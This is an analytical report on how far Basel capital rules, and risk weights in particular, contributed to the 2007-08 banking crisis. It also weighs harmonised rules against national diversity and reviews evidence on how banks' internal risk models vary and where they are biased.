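Nearly all the risk here stayed with the banks, although securitisation was supposed to move it to investors. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors lost $68 billion if the assets lost 5% of their value, and $204 billion if they lost 15%. Outside investors lost between $2 billion and $5 billion. These totals depend on assumed loss rates because most banks did not publish their actual losses. The American bank State Street did, and it lost about 23% before tax.

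The share prices of 88 banks fit this account. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits, after adjustment for size, funding and country. Over all of August, the gap was 2.3 points. From January to July, there was no significant link between conduits and share prices, so investors had apparently not seen the danger.

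Conduits could badly weaken a bank, but at these loss rates few banks would have failed from them alone. A 15% loss on ABN Amro's conduits would have cost it $10 billion, a third of its tier 1 capital. For Citigroup, the same rate gives $14 billion, or 15%. Both banks had other losses to absorb at the same time. Citigroup wrote down $18 billion in the last quarter of 2007, and all but $1 billion of that came directly or indirectly from highly rated tranches. Erel and colleagues' figures imply that it had about $108 billion of these tranches on its balance sheet a year earlier. At the 20% weight, that amount would have needed $1.7 billion of capital. (Citigroup held part of it in its trading accounts, where the requirement depended on VaR instead.)

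### Risk models and forced selling

The VaR models also did badly. Daníelsson quotes Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer as saying that the bank saw price moves of 25 standard deviations "several days in a row" in August 2007. If returns are normally distributed, a loss that large should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years, so the model's estimate of volatility or its assumption about the distribution must have been badly wrong. A strategist at Lehman Brothers said that events models predicted would happen once in 10,000 years had happened three days in a row.

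Both men were talking about trades that computer models had selected, mainly in ordinary securities, not about the mortgage tranches on which banks later lost the most. Their remarks are good evidence that the models failed in a crisis, but they don't show how often each bank's losses exceeded the VaR behind its capital requirement.

Daníelsson's own test casts some doubt on the idea that all banks followed one model. He estimated the one-day 99% VaR of $1,000 of IBM shares on 1 May 2008, using five common methods and three lengths of price history. The results ranged from $17.70 to $32.60, and he found no satisfactory way to choose the best. If VaR limits drove the selling, two banks with the same shares could have reached their limits at quite different times. With one year of prices, the minimum the Basel Committee allowed, the range narrowed to between $21.30 and $27.60.

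Erel and colleagues note that losses on tranches left banks short of capital, and that the banks responded by raising more capital, cutting new lending and selling assets at low prices. This is consistent with the selling loop that critics had predicted in 2000. It does not prove that VaR rules caused the loop, because a bank that has lost its short-term funding must also sell, whatever its models show. The run on commercial paper began with investors who were not subject to Basel capital requirements.

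### The case that the rules were a main cause

In *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argue that capital rules did more than greed or reckless pay to cause the crisis. They emphasize the US rule of 2001. A banker who wanted to gamble for a bonus, they reason, would have bought the riskier tranches, which paid more interest. Banks instead bought AAA tranches, whose obvious attraction was their low capital requirement.

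This is a good argument against the simplest story about bonuses, but banks could have had other motives for holding AAA tranches. Erel and colleagues point out that a senior tranche pays in full except in a very bad downturn, when governments are most likely to rescue large banks. A bank that counted on a rescue would therefore prefer such tranches. Bankers whose pay depended on profits relative to required capital would also have preferred AAA tranches to risky ones, so the capital rule and bonuses together could have encouraged banks to hold them.

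Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* that harmonised rules gave banks around the world a reason to follow broadly similar strategies, so that a regulatory error contributed to a global crisis. She proposes a way for countries to depart from the Basel rules. Philip Booth takes the same view in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)*. He thinks the rules favoured highly rated securitised mortgages and government bonds over ordinary mortgages, and that this flaw affected many countries at once because the accord was international.

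Levinson points out that under Basel II, a foreign bank needed less capital to lend to an Icelandic bank than to a highly rated multinational company, because Iceland's government had a strong credit rating. All three of the country's major banks then failed. He also argues that the third pillar, which relied on investors to punish risky banks, had the opposite effect. Banks with the best shareholder returns before 2007 were among those the crisis hit hardest, so investors had been rewarding risk.

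### Which banks held the tranches

If the low risk weight was the main reason banks bought AAA tranches, most banks under the rule should have bought them. Erel and colleagues tested this on 231 publicly traded US bank holding companies. Banks did not report these tranches separately, so the researchers worked out the amounts from regulatory filings that sorted securities by risk weight, subtracting the securities with government backing.

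At the end of 2006, the median bank had only 0.15% of its assets in highly rated tranches, and the average was 1.1%. The 14 banks with large trading operations averaged 4.8%. With off-balance-sheet vehicles included, Citigroup had 10.7%, Bank of America 5.1% and JPMorgan Chase 4.3%. The figures for these three banks are upper limits, because the vehicles also held other assets. Citigroup's common equity was 6.3% of its assets, so a 60% fall in the value of its tranches would have wiped out that equity.

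The best predictor of a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches was whether it securitised loans itself. The 49 banks that did held about 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in these tranches than similar banks that did not. They may have kept tranches as inventory to sell, to reassure buyers, or because they thought they understood them. The differences between banks did not fit capital relief as the main motive. Banks with little regulatory capital to spare did not hold significantly more tranches. Neither did banks that had raised their leverage most around the 2001 rule change, or banks that could use VaR to set their trading capital, once the researchers allowed for size.

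Erel and colleagues also compared the rival explanations of banks' behaviour. Among banks with more than $50 billion of assets, the share held in highly rated tranches did not rise further with size, as it should have if larger banks were more confident of a rescue. Holdings were not linked to the chief executive's bonus or share ownership, or to the independence of the bank's risk managers, though the researchers had no data on individual traders' pay.

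The study still does not rule out that the rules did serious damage. It omits investment banks and European banks. Three banks held half of the tranches in the sample, and a regression across 231 banks reveals little about why those three held so many. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that if banks securitised loans partly for capital relief, some of the link between securitisation and holdings could also be an effect of the rules. They also accept that banks used off-balance-sheet vehicles to save capital, which fits the evidence on conduits.

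The tranches did affect how banks fared. From July 2007 to December 2008, the fifth of banks with the largest holdings of highly rated tranches had share returns about 14 percentage points lower than the fifth with the smallest, after adjustment for other differences. Before the crisis, these banks had not looked riskier on measures such as leverage and profit volatility, so a supervisor who used those measures would not have picked them out.

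The wide spread in holdings is a problem for Romano's argument. The 231 banks all faced the same low risk weight but responded very differently, so the rule did not by itself make them alike. Still, a handful of very large banks with the same exposure can be enough to cause a crisis.

### What comparisons between countries can tell

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008, the worst period for banks since the Great Depression. Returns were higher at banks with less leverage and lower at those that depended on short-term borrowing in the capital markets. In a 2009 working version, they also found higher returns at large banks that had more tier 1 capital and more deposits at the end of 2006. According to Gorton, in *Discussion of: "Why Did Some Banks Perform Better during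 the Credit Crisis?"*, that version covered 98 banks with more than $50 billion of assets. The sample excluded banks with deposits below 20% of assets and so missed some of the most fragile banks, among them Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that had relied heavily on market funding.

Beltratti and Stulz report in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* that differences in regulation between countries were unrelated to bank performance, with one exception. Large banks did better, and reduced their lending less, in countries that put more restrictions on what banks could do. This comparison can't show that the Basel accords were harmless, because it detects only the effects of things that vary between countries. If a common rule weakened banks everywhere equally, it would lower their average return without creating differences between countries. Beltratti and Stulz also say that they did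 not study why the crisis happened.

Another test of the accord is whether its risk-weighted capital ratio identified the weak banks. Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (cited by Acharya and colleagues) found that the leverage ratio predicted banks' share returns in the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did. If a measure that ignores risk predicts better, either the weights were wrong or banks had learned to get round them. This weakness was not new, since Estrella, Park and Peristiani had found that simple leverage ratios predicted US bank failures in the early 1990s just as well as risk-weighted ratios did.

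Canadian banks came through the crisis fairly well. Booth says this was because Canada did not follow the international approach, but Canada was a founding member of the Basel Committee and applied its accords, so its banks had much the same risk weights as others. Its supervisor also went beyond the accord by setting target capital ratios above 8% and limiting total assets to a multiple of capital. Canadian house prices also did not collapse as American ones did. The case shows that a country could apply the Basel weights and still have sound banks, but not how much the stricter national rules helped and how much the better housing market did.

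### The other explanations

Some rival explanations overlap with the criticism of the accords. The simplest is that banks had too little capital of any kind. In the sample of Acharya and colleagues, total assets were 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 and 2.2 times in 2006, so the average risk weight fell from about 56% to 45%. At the 2006 average, a bank with the minimum capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets would have had capital equal to 3.6% of its total assets, and only half of that had to be tier 1. Levinson notes that governments protected holders of tier 2 securities in nearly all the rescues, so tier 2 capital absorbed almost no losses. A bank with the minimum tier 1 capital could have failed after losing 1.8% of its assets.

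Most banks held more capital than the minimum, and the average ratio of equity to assets in the same sample was 5.4%. But the Basel Committee chose the low minimum, counted weak securities as capital and set many of the risk weights, so blaming the crisis on thin capital also partly blames the accords.

Dependence on short-term funding is a better-supported explanation of the crisis than most. It accounts for the speed of the crisis and fits the bank-level results. Levinson blames the Committee for not including in Basel II a strong requirement to hold enough cash and liquid assets. Banks had relied on short-term funding long before the accords, but regulators rewarded it in the case of conduits, because a bank could hold less capital by financing five-year assets with 30-day paper under a liquidity guarantee.

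Wrong credit ratings hurt every investor who trusted them, including those the Basel rules did not cover. Daníelsson recounts how Moody's rated a pool of 2,393 mortgages worth $413 million. One analyst had one day to examine the credit data, and Moody's did not check the loan applications, in which its later review found serious problems. The agencies often used data from years without a recession, which hid how much mortgage defaults rise together in a downturn. In February 2007, Moody's also found that an error in its model had raised the ratings of another type of complex product by up to four notches. These products kept their AAA rating until January 2008, and Standard & Poor's had also rated them AAA.

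Regulators did not create these mistakes, but they spread their effects by tying capital requirements to ratings. A bank that distrusted an AAA rating had the same low capital minimum as one that believed it. Daníelsson suspects that many buyers did understand the risk, since AAA vehicles paid about 2 percentage points more than AAA company bonds. Such buyers would have found the rating useful because it satisfied the rules, whether or not they thought it was accurate.

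Other critics blame US housing policy for encouraging loans to people who could not repay. Daníelsson stresses that brokers earned a fee for each loan and lost nothing if it failed. Housing policy and poor lending standards can help explain why there were so many bad American mortgages, but not why banks elsewhere bought the risk with so little capital. European banks sponsored all ten of the largest conduits in January 2007, and five of those, with $109 billion of commercial paper, held mainly American assets.

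### Wrong weights and uniform rules

The evidence that wrong risk weights contributed to the crisis is strong for conduits. Banks with little equity used conduits most, conduit growth resumed when US regulators confirmed the exemption, and countries that gave no exemption had no conduits. The evidence is weaker for tranches that banks held on their balance sheets. The 20% weight was far too low for the losses that followed, so banks that owned these tranches had too little capital. But the low weight does not explain why some banks bought so many tranches while most bought almost none. With a higher weight, banks that securitised loans would probably still have kept some tranches, though with more capital behind them.

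The wrong risk weights can fairly be called an important contributing cause of the crisis. They weakened large banks and gave them a reason to take on risks that investors could pass back to them within weeks. Calling the weights the main cause would overstate their role, because falling house prices and poor ratings would have caused heavy losses under almost any rule, and a run can bring down even a bank with a better capital ratio.

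There is much less evidence for the separate charge that uniform rules made banks fail together. The best evidence is that the rules in the United States and most of Europe had the same gap for liquidity guarantees, and that banks in both places used it to finance similar assets. If only one country had had this gap, fewer banks would have been at risk. However, US regulators made the two decisions that mattered most for American banks, the ratings rule of 2001 and the exemption of 2004, without any international obligation, and they would probably have made them under a purely national system too. Banks in different countries also had shared exposures for reasons outside the accords, including their reliance on the same rating agencies and money market funds, and a worldwide market in American mortgages.

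Showing that uniformity did much of the harm would require finding countries that wanted a better rule but could not adopt it because of Basel. Spain and Portugal are evidence against the claim, since both kept a stricter rule for conduits within the accord. Spain's stricter rule still did not make its banks safe. Many of its savings banks stayed out of the run on conduits in August 2007 but failed a few years later because of loans to property developers at home.

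## One world rule or several: the argument after the crisis

Spain and Portugal kept a stricter rule for conduits without leaving the Basel accord. After the crisis, Roberta Romano argued that countries should be free to go much further and replace the Basel rules with their own. The economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner instead wanted banks to hold more capital if they resembled one another, and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England wanted a far simpler rule. These last two proposals could work under a single world standard, while Romano's requires countries to differ.

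### Why a common error spreads

Romano's 2014 article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, argues that all regulators make mistakes, and that a mistake in one country's rule mostly harms that country, while a mistake in a common rule draws banks everywhere into the same losing business. She was cautious about how much this explains, saying in a lecture reported in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* that without Basel's common incentives, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S."

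Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, reports that in January 2007 commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of asset-backed commercial paper in US dollars, $412 billion of it by banks from outside the United States. Before the crisis, banks also held more mortgage securities on average than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds did. Romano infers that investors who had no Basel capital requirement to reduce did not think these securities worth buying. But banks differed from those investors in other ways. Many banks created the securities and kept some as inventory, and banks had more reason to expect a rescue.

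Romano accepts that banks would herd even without Basel, but she argues that a low risk weight gives them a focal point, an asset every bank recognizes as the obvious choice. Since banks need the least capital for that asset, they have the least protection against a fall in its value.

She also thinks regulators cannot avoid such mistakes by studying harder, because a sound rule can become a bad one. In the 1980s most people with mortgages had good credit and a large stake in their homes, so a lower risk weight for mortgages was plausible. The lower weight was still in place in the mid-2000s, when lenders were making subprime loans that many borrowers could repay only if house prices rose and they refinanced. Subprime loans had also performed well from 1998 to 2006, so even an attentive regulator had little data showing that they were risky.

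Banks' responses to a rule are equally hard to foresee. Romano borrows a comparison from research on terrorism: a ban on box cutters in aircraft cabins leads terrorists to plan a different attack, whereas a stricter building code does not change the chance of an earthquake. Experts also disagree about how to define and measure systemic risk, which is roughly the risk that trouble in the financial system will seriously harm the economy. One survey found ten definitions and 31 ways to measure it.

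She objects to some common rules, but not all. She thinks countries could share a simple leverage ratio without giving their banks the same strategy, because it does little to steer banks towards particular assets.

### How a country would leave the rule

Romano's mechanism would work inside the Basel framework, and no country would have to use it.

1. A country proposes to replace part of the Basel rules with a rule of its own.
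2. Regulators from other countries review the proposal.
3. They approve it if they are satisfied about its effect on global systemic risk.
4. They then monitor that effect for as long as the departure lasts.
5. If they find that it has increased systemic risk, they disallow it.

Her example is a country that replaces risk-weighted requirements with a leverage ratio and a duty to issue subordinated debt. Holders of such debt should charge a risky bank more interest, unless they expect governments to protect them as in the crisis.

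According to AIIFL, a financial-law institute in Hong Kong that summarised an earlier version of the paper, Romano wanted to encourage departures, not just permit them, because regulators learn little when every country has the same rule. They could compare US banks, which may not trade for their own profit in most markets, with British banks, which must separate retail deposits from investment banking. Romano would also assign different rules to banks at random where politics allows. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission varied its restrictions on short selling at random. It changed the rule after finding that relaxing the restrictions did not do the harm that company managers had predicted.

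Evidence about bank failures would come much more slowly. If a departure doubled a country's chance of a banking crisis from 2% to 4% a year, the country would still have a 36% chance of seeing no crisis in 25 years, compared with 60% under the old rule. Reviewers could not wait for the outcome, so they would have to judge the departure by some measure of systemic risk, and Romano herself argues that nobody has a reliable one. Her mechanism therefore relies on the kind of knowledge she says regulators lack, although spotting a dangerous departure may be easier than designing the best rule for everyone.

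The reviewers would also have little power to disallow a departure, because the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. A country can already depart from the Committee's standards, and the reviewers could do little more than criticise it in public. The mechanism would mainly let a country with a good alternative show investors that other regulators had examined that alternative.

### Charging banks for being alike

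Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, think banks would become too similar even without regulation. Banks hope to be rescued if they fail together, and managers fear being wrong alone. A bank that copies others makes joint failures more likely but bears only part of the cost. Banks also insure one another too heavily, which reduces single failures but increases joint ones. If this is right, replacing one world rule with many would leave most of the pressure towards similarity. Goodhart and Wagner think regulators add to that pressure by promoting "best practice" in risk management, which would eventually give every bank the same system and the same reaction to a shock.

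One proposal would tie each bank's capital requirement to the correlation between its profits or share price and those of the banking sector. If the average requirement were 8%, the least correlated bank might need 6% and the most correlated 10%. A bank could lower its requirement by lending in different markets, using different models or relying on different sources of funds. Regulators would not have to decide which kind of difference was best.

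Correlations between banks rise in a crisis, so a capital charge based on their level would increase at every bank just when capital was scarce. Goodhart and Wagner would therefore base the charge on how each bank ranks against the others. But if all banks became more alike at the same pace, their ranks would not change and the average requirement would stay at 8%. The charge would also depend on share prices, which reflect only what investors know. In the first half of 2007, share prices showed no significant link with banks' conduits, so the charge could have missed that shared exposure.

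### A simpler common rule

Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, blame complexity more than uniformity. A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. They argue that regulators should also use simple rules when they know too little to estimate the odds, because a model with many parameters and little data is fitted to chance events in the past as if they were lasting patterns. In one study they cite, sophisticated investment strategies needed more than 3,000 months of data, about 250 years, to do better than splitting money equally between assets. Banks' credit models typically had 20 to 30 years of data, and a large bank's models could contain millions of parameters. The rulebook had also grown, to 347 pages in Basel II and 616 in Basel III.

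Haldane and Madouros tested whether capital ratios from before the crisis predicted which banks would fail.

| Sample | Failures | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 banks worldwide with over $100 billion in assets | 37 | Not significant | Significant at the 1% level |
| About 8,500 insured US banks, most of them small | 442 | Significant at the 1% level | Not significant at the 10% level |

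Among the large banks, "failure" includes any bank that needed government intervention. The leverage ratios of those that failed had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors'. For the small US banks, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor of failure. American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* reports a test of about 8,000 US banks by The Clearing House, a banking industry group. Banks with higher risk-weighted ratios failed less often, but those with higher leverage ratios failed more often. The group had an interest in this result, but Haldane and Madouros's figures also favour the risk-weighted ratio for small US banks.

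Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. US banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have led some of them to choose riskier assets, and a risk-weighted ratio would detect that. Or risk weights may work better for banks with simple loans. They also compared a model that used five indicators of a bank's health with simpler models. When they estimated the models on samples of 100 banks, each single indicator predicted failures among other banks better than all five together. With 1,000 banks, the five-indicator model still did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

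A leverage ratio would not have stopped banks from wanting the same assets. In the earlier example, a AAA tranche returned 25% on its required capital and a company bond 2.5%, a tenfold difference. If both needed 3% capital, the tranche would return 13.3% and the bond 6.7%, so the tranche would still be the better choice, but by a factor of two. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a Bank of England press summary, Haldane recommends giving the leverage ratio equal standing with risk-weighted ratios, trusting internal models less and letting experienced supervisors use more judgment.

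### Rules made for other countries' banks

Many countries follow the Basel standards although they had no part in writing them. In a 2015 survey of 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee, 90 were adopting or preparing to adopt parts of Basel II, and 81 were doing the same with Basel III. Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019), in *Mind the gap*, studied why poorer countries adopt the standards. Politicians in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda wanted to attract foreign investors, and large Nigerian banks wanted to reassure regulators abroad. Advice from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank sometimes encouraged adoption too.

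The rules often fit poorer countries badly. Basel II's standardised approach needs credit ratings, but in many of these countries agencies rate only the largest companies. Basel III deals at length with derivatives and wholesale funding, whereas a bigger danger for these countries may be a fall in commodity prices or a sudden outflow of foreign capital. Most of them already require more capital than Basel III does, so the burden comes from the rules' complexity, which takes up the time of a small supervisory staff. Romano also cites a study of 83 countries from 1960 to 2000, in which countries with weak institutions that had financial crises grew faster on average than those that stayed stable. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the right amount of caution may vary between countries.

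Beck and colleagues argue that telling poorer countries to adopt the standards slowly is little help, because those countries would still lack a way to show investors that their banks are sound. They want the Committee to design standards that countries can scale down. Many regulators already adopt only some of the rules, taking the new definition of capital or the leverage ratio and leaving out internal models. The Philippines changed the risk weights for small companies so that banks would keep lending to them.

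### The case for one rule

Defenders of harmonisation first warn that countries may compete for banks by loosening their rules. A country that lowers its capital requirement can attract banks, jobs and tax revenue, while other countries bear part of the cost if those banks fail. Even a small difference in requirements can be enough to move business. If shareholders want 5 percentage points more than the riskless rate, a bank that needs 6% capital instead of 8% saves 0.1% of the loan each year, about what banks earned on conduit assets before the crisis. A bank can book the loan through a subsidiary abroad, and regulators at home then face pressure to match the lower requirement.

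Japan's lenient rules before 1988, and American bankers' complaints about them, support this argument. The accord set a minimum that weaker regulators could not go below without other countries noticing, though it did not permanently narrow the differences in capital ratios between countries.

The economist Dani Rodrik would accept more national variety than Romano. He would leave most regulation to individual countries and let them restrict cross-border finance that undercuts their rules. This would protect a strict country from lax ones, but it would also reduce international banking.

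Common rules also let investors compare banks. Two banks in different countries might each have $50 million of company loans, weighted at 100%, $50 million of mortgages and $8 million of capital. If the first country weights mortgages at 50% and the second at 35%, the first bank's capital ratio is 10.7% and the second's is 11.9%. An investor who did not know the national weights would think the second bank safer. *Basel uniformity fades as members defy dress code*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports warnings from senior bankers and former regulators that national differences were putting such comparisons at risk. In *Resilience and reliability guiding Basel III implementation*, François-Louis Michaud (2026), executive director of the European Banking Authority, argues more widely that broadly similar rules for international banks support both stability and fair competition.

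Supervising banks across borders also takes less work under a common rule. A bank with subsidiaries in 20 countries can calculate its risk-weighted assets once, and its supervisors can discuss the result without converting it from one country's rules to another's. Vietnam's regulators wanted the Basel standards for this reason when they opened their market to foreign banks. Romano replies that securities regulators cooperate through written agreements although their rules differ. Those agreements show that supervisors can exchange information without a common rule, but bank supervisors would still have to reconcile 20 sets of figures for one bank.

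### Whether different rules make different banks

Suppose five countries write their own rules, and each has a 10% chance of setting a dangerously low weight for a particular asset. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five make this error is 0.001%, compared with 10% under a common rule, but the chance that at least one does rises to 41%. Separate rules therefore make a worldwide error much less likely and a local error more likely. This is an improvement if a crisis stays within the country that made the error, but it is doubtful that a crisis in the United States would.

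The errors in different countries' rules may not be independent either. American and most European rules differed in other ways before 2007, but both had the gap that let banks build conduits. Spain and Portugal had closed that gap and had no conduits. This is the best evidence that a different rule can change what banks hold, but for that to help, the rule has to differ on the asset that later causes losses. Regulators who read the same research and use the same credit ratings may all overlook that asset's risk.

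Banks can also differ under one rule. US banks bought very different amounts of AAA tranches, and Europe's co-operative banks differ from commercial banks in their ownership. In *Appreciating diversity*, Ghosh (2012) wants regulators to treat co-operatives differently, and cites evidence that Italian co-operatives and the Dutch Rabobank came through the crisis well. But the three French co-operative groups took public money after losing heavily through their investment arms, which did the same kind of business as commercial banks.

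### Departures and favours

A regulator who wants to help domestic banks will describe the change as suited to local conditions. Romano's own history of the accords shows how common this is. The definition of core capital included deferred tax assets, which helped Japanese banks; mortgage servicing rights, which helped American ones; and minority stakes in other financial firms, which helped French and German ones. Basel III limited all three but did not remove them. Under Romano's proposal, the reviewers of departures would come from the same institutions as the officials who made these bargains, and they could trade approvals as those officials traded definitions. Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, observes in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that supervisors are skilled at presenting departures as minor variations when it suits them.

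Checking whether a departure lowers capital requirements is a useful start but not enough, because the same departure can raise them in a country where banks lend mainly for mortgages and lower them in one where banks lend mainly to companies. Suppose a country replaced the 8% risk-weighted minimum with a 5% leverage ratio. A mortgage lender with an average risk weight of 30% would need $5 million of capital for each $100 million of assets instead of $2.4 million. A company lender with an average weight of 100% would need $5 million instead of $8 million.

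A British regulator's account in Eurofi (2024) suggests a better test, which is to accept national differences where evidence about the domestic market supports them and the standard keeps its core strength. Reviewers could ask for that evidence in advance, along with an estimate of how much each large bank would gain. This would expose the most obvious favours to banks, but it would be less useful for loans to small companies, where a lower risk weight could reflect good local data, political pressure or both.

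### A common floor with stricter national rules

Because the Basel standards are minimums, countries can set stricter ones without permission. A higher ratio alone makes banks safer but adds little variety, because it leaves the risk weights unchanged. If the minimum is 12% instead of 8%, a AAA tranche with a 20% weight still needs only a fifth as much capital as a company bond weighted at 100%.

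Other additions do change what banks want to hold. Spain's and Portugal's treatment of conduits had this effect, and a leverage ratio or a higher risk weight for one asset can too. Countries have also used tools outside the Basel rules, such as limits on how much people may borrow. Romano cites a study of 12 kinds of such policies in 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. She concedes that US regulators could have raised the capital requirement for subprime mortgages on their own. They did not, partly because both parties wanted more low-income people to own homes, and partly because lenders outside the banking system made many of the loans.

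This weakens the case for her mechanism. The most important error in the crisis was too little capital, which any country could have corrected within the accord. Her proposal would add most for countries that want to replace risk weights altogether, or to require less capital where the Committee requires too much. Those are also the cases where it is hardest to tell a sound departure from a favour to banks.

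A minimum standard preserves variety only if lawmakers let countries exceed it. In *EU Implementation of Basel III in the Shadow of Euro Crisis*, Atik (2014) counts the European Union's treatment of one of the norms as a fixed obligation among its departures from Basel III. A fixed level leaves member countries no room to require more. Even where the law allows stricter rules, a regulator who sets them has to answer the objection that American bankers raised in 1983, that their foreign competitors will take the business.

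## What tests of banks' internal models found, 2013–2022

Goodhart and Wagner wanted regulators to encourage banks to use different risk models. Large banks' models already gave very different answers. The Basel Committee found this by giving many banks the same trades or the same list of borrowers and asking each bank to apply its own models, so the differences could not come from what the banks owned.

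The Committee published three of these exercises in 2013. They show that the banks did not all use the same model, but not whether most of the models were wrong in the same direction. Researchers had to compare banks' estimates with actual defaults to find that out.

### The same trades

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes the first exercise, in which fifteen banks ran their trading models on a set of simple positions. For a diversified portfolio, about a quarter of the variation in required capital came from the multipliers that supervisors applied to value at risk. Some supervisors also did not let banks count diversification between types of risk. Most of the rest came from a few of the banks' modelling choices.

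In June 2013, 17 banks in nine jurisdictions repeated the test with a wider range of trades. The Basel Committee's second trading-book report under its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gives the results, including the capital each bank would need for two broad portfolios.

| Portfolio | Multipliers | Lowest (€ million) | Median (€ million) | Highest (€ million) | Standard deviation relative to mean |
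|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler trades | As supervisors set them | 8.6 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 24% |
| Simpler trades | All set to 3 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 18.5 | 26% |
| All trades | As supervisors set them | 6.3 | 15.3 | 19.7 | 26% |
| All trades | All set to 3 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 30% |

One bank needed three times as much capital as another for the same trades. Giving every bank the same multiplier did not narrow the gap, so this time nearly all the variation came from the banks' own choices.

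The length of the price history that banks used was one of the most important choices. When the Committee recalculated VaR using the same length of history and two other assumptions for every bank, the variation fell by about a third. The rest arose because banks calculated different past profits and losses for the same trades. Banks also differed in how much diversification reduced their VaR. For the portfolio of all trades, one bank's VaR was 60% lower than the sum of the VaRs of its parts, and another's was 87% lower.

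These results do not rule out the selling loop that Persaud and others had described. Suppose one bank's VaR rises overnight from €2 million to €4 million and another's from €6 million to €12 million. If each bank has set its limit at the old figure, both must sell half their positions, even though their models gave different figures before and after the rise. The exercise recorded VaR over ten trading days and did not test how it would change after a shock. The differences in price history are more reassuring, because they would lead banks to sell at different times.

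Ten of the banks also tested hedged securitisation positions. Their figures varied most for a charge that supervisors used as a floor under the model results, because banks calculated it from their own estimates of default risk. A floor does little to limit differences between models if its inputs come from similar models.

### The same borrowers

The Basel Committee's July 2013 report, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, covers loans. The Committee gave 32 banks in 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. For each borrower it was exposed to, a bank reported its estimate of the probability of default (PD) and, if it used the advanced IRB approach, the loss given default (LGD). The Committee then compared each bank's risk weights with the median for the same borrowers.

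To show how the differences in risk weights affected capital, the study assumed that every bank reported a capital ratio of 10%, then recalculated each ratio using the median risk weights. For 22 of the 32 banks, the result was within 1 percentage point of 10%. Of the other ten, eight had higher ratios and two had lower ones, so most of the outliers had been more cautious than their peers. The largest rise was 1.8 points, and the largest fall was 2.2 points, which left that bank at 7.8%, below the 8% minimum.

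The calculation changed only the weights on loans to governments, banks and companies, which made up about 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets for credit risk. The effect would have been much larger if the weights on other loans had differed by as much. The Committee doubted that they did, partly because banks often had more data on those loans.

Banks disagreed most about loss given default (LGD). For many governments, the middle half of banks' estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Since required capital is proportional to LGD, gaps that wide can double a bank's requirement. Giving every bank the median LGD reduced the variation in risk weights for governments by about 70%, compared with almost half when every bank was given the median probability of default (PD).

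The banks largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier. This matters for the claim that the rules drew banks into the same assets, because a bank chooses between loans by comparing their capital requirements. If one bank's risk estimates are all half of another's, the two banks hold different amounts of capital but still find the same borrowers cheapest to lend to.

At all but two of the banks, the IRB approach gave lower average risk weights for loans to banks and companies than the standardised approach. That could mean that most banks were too optimistic, or that these large borrowers were safer than the standardised weights implied. The exercise could not settle this, because nobody knew the borrowers' true risk.

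### Shared estimates and shared bias

Banks have shared estimates if they give the same figure for the same borrower. They have a shared bias if their figures tend to be wrong in the same direction, even if the figures all differ. Suppose four banks estimate the probability of default (PD) of a group of companies whose true PD is 1%.

| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | Bank D | Banks with too little capital |
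|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cancel out | 0.70% | 0.90% | 1.10% | 1.30% | 2 |
| Every estimate is 25% lower | 0.53% | 0.68% | 0.83% | 0.98% | 4 |

The banks disagree equally in both rows, with Bank A 30% below the median and Bank D 30% above it. A test that compares banks with their median, as the Basel Committee's did, cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second row, however, the disagreement does not protect the system, because all four banks are short of capital.

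In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig looked for such a bias in German business loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 that adopted the IRB approach made about half the loans. Supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, over several years. From 2008 to 2012, the same bank therefore used its PD estimates to set the capital requirement for some loans, while for others it reported estimates but still used the standardised approach.

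| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | PD estimate sets the requirement | PD estimate does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The default estimates used to set capital requirements were below actual defaults in every year, through both the recession and the recovery. The other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

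The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. When a company borrowed from two of these banks and only one of them used its estimate to set capital requirements, that bank's PD was 22% to 29% lower than the other's. For a typical company, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. They calculated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for their IRB loans, an increase of 76%, if actual default rates had replaced their estimates. That total is rough, because the IRB formula requires a long-run average and these five years included a deep recession.

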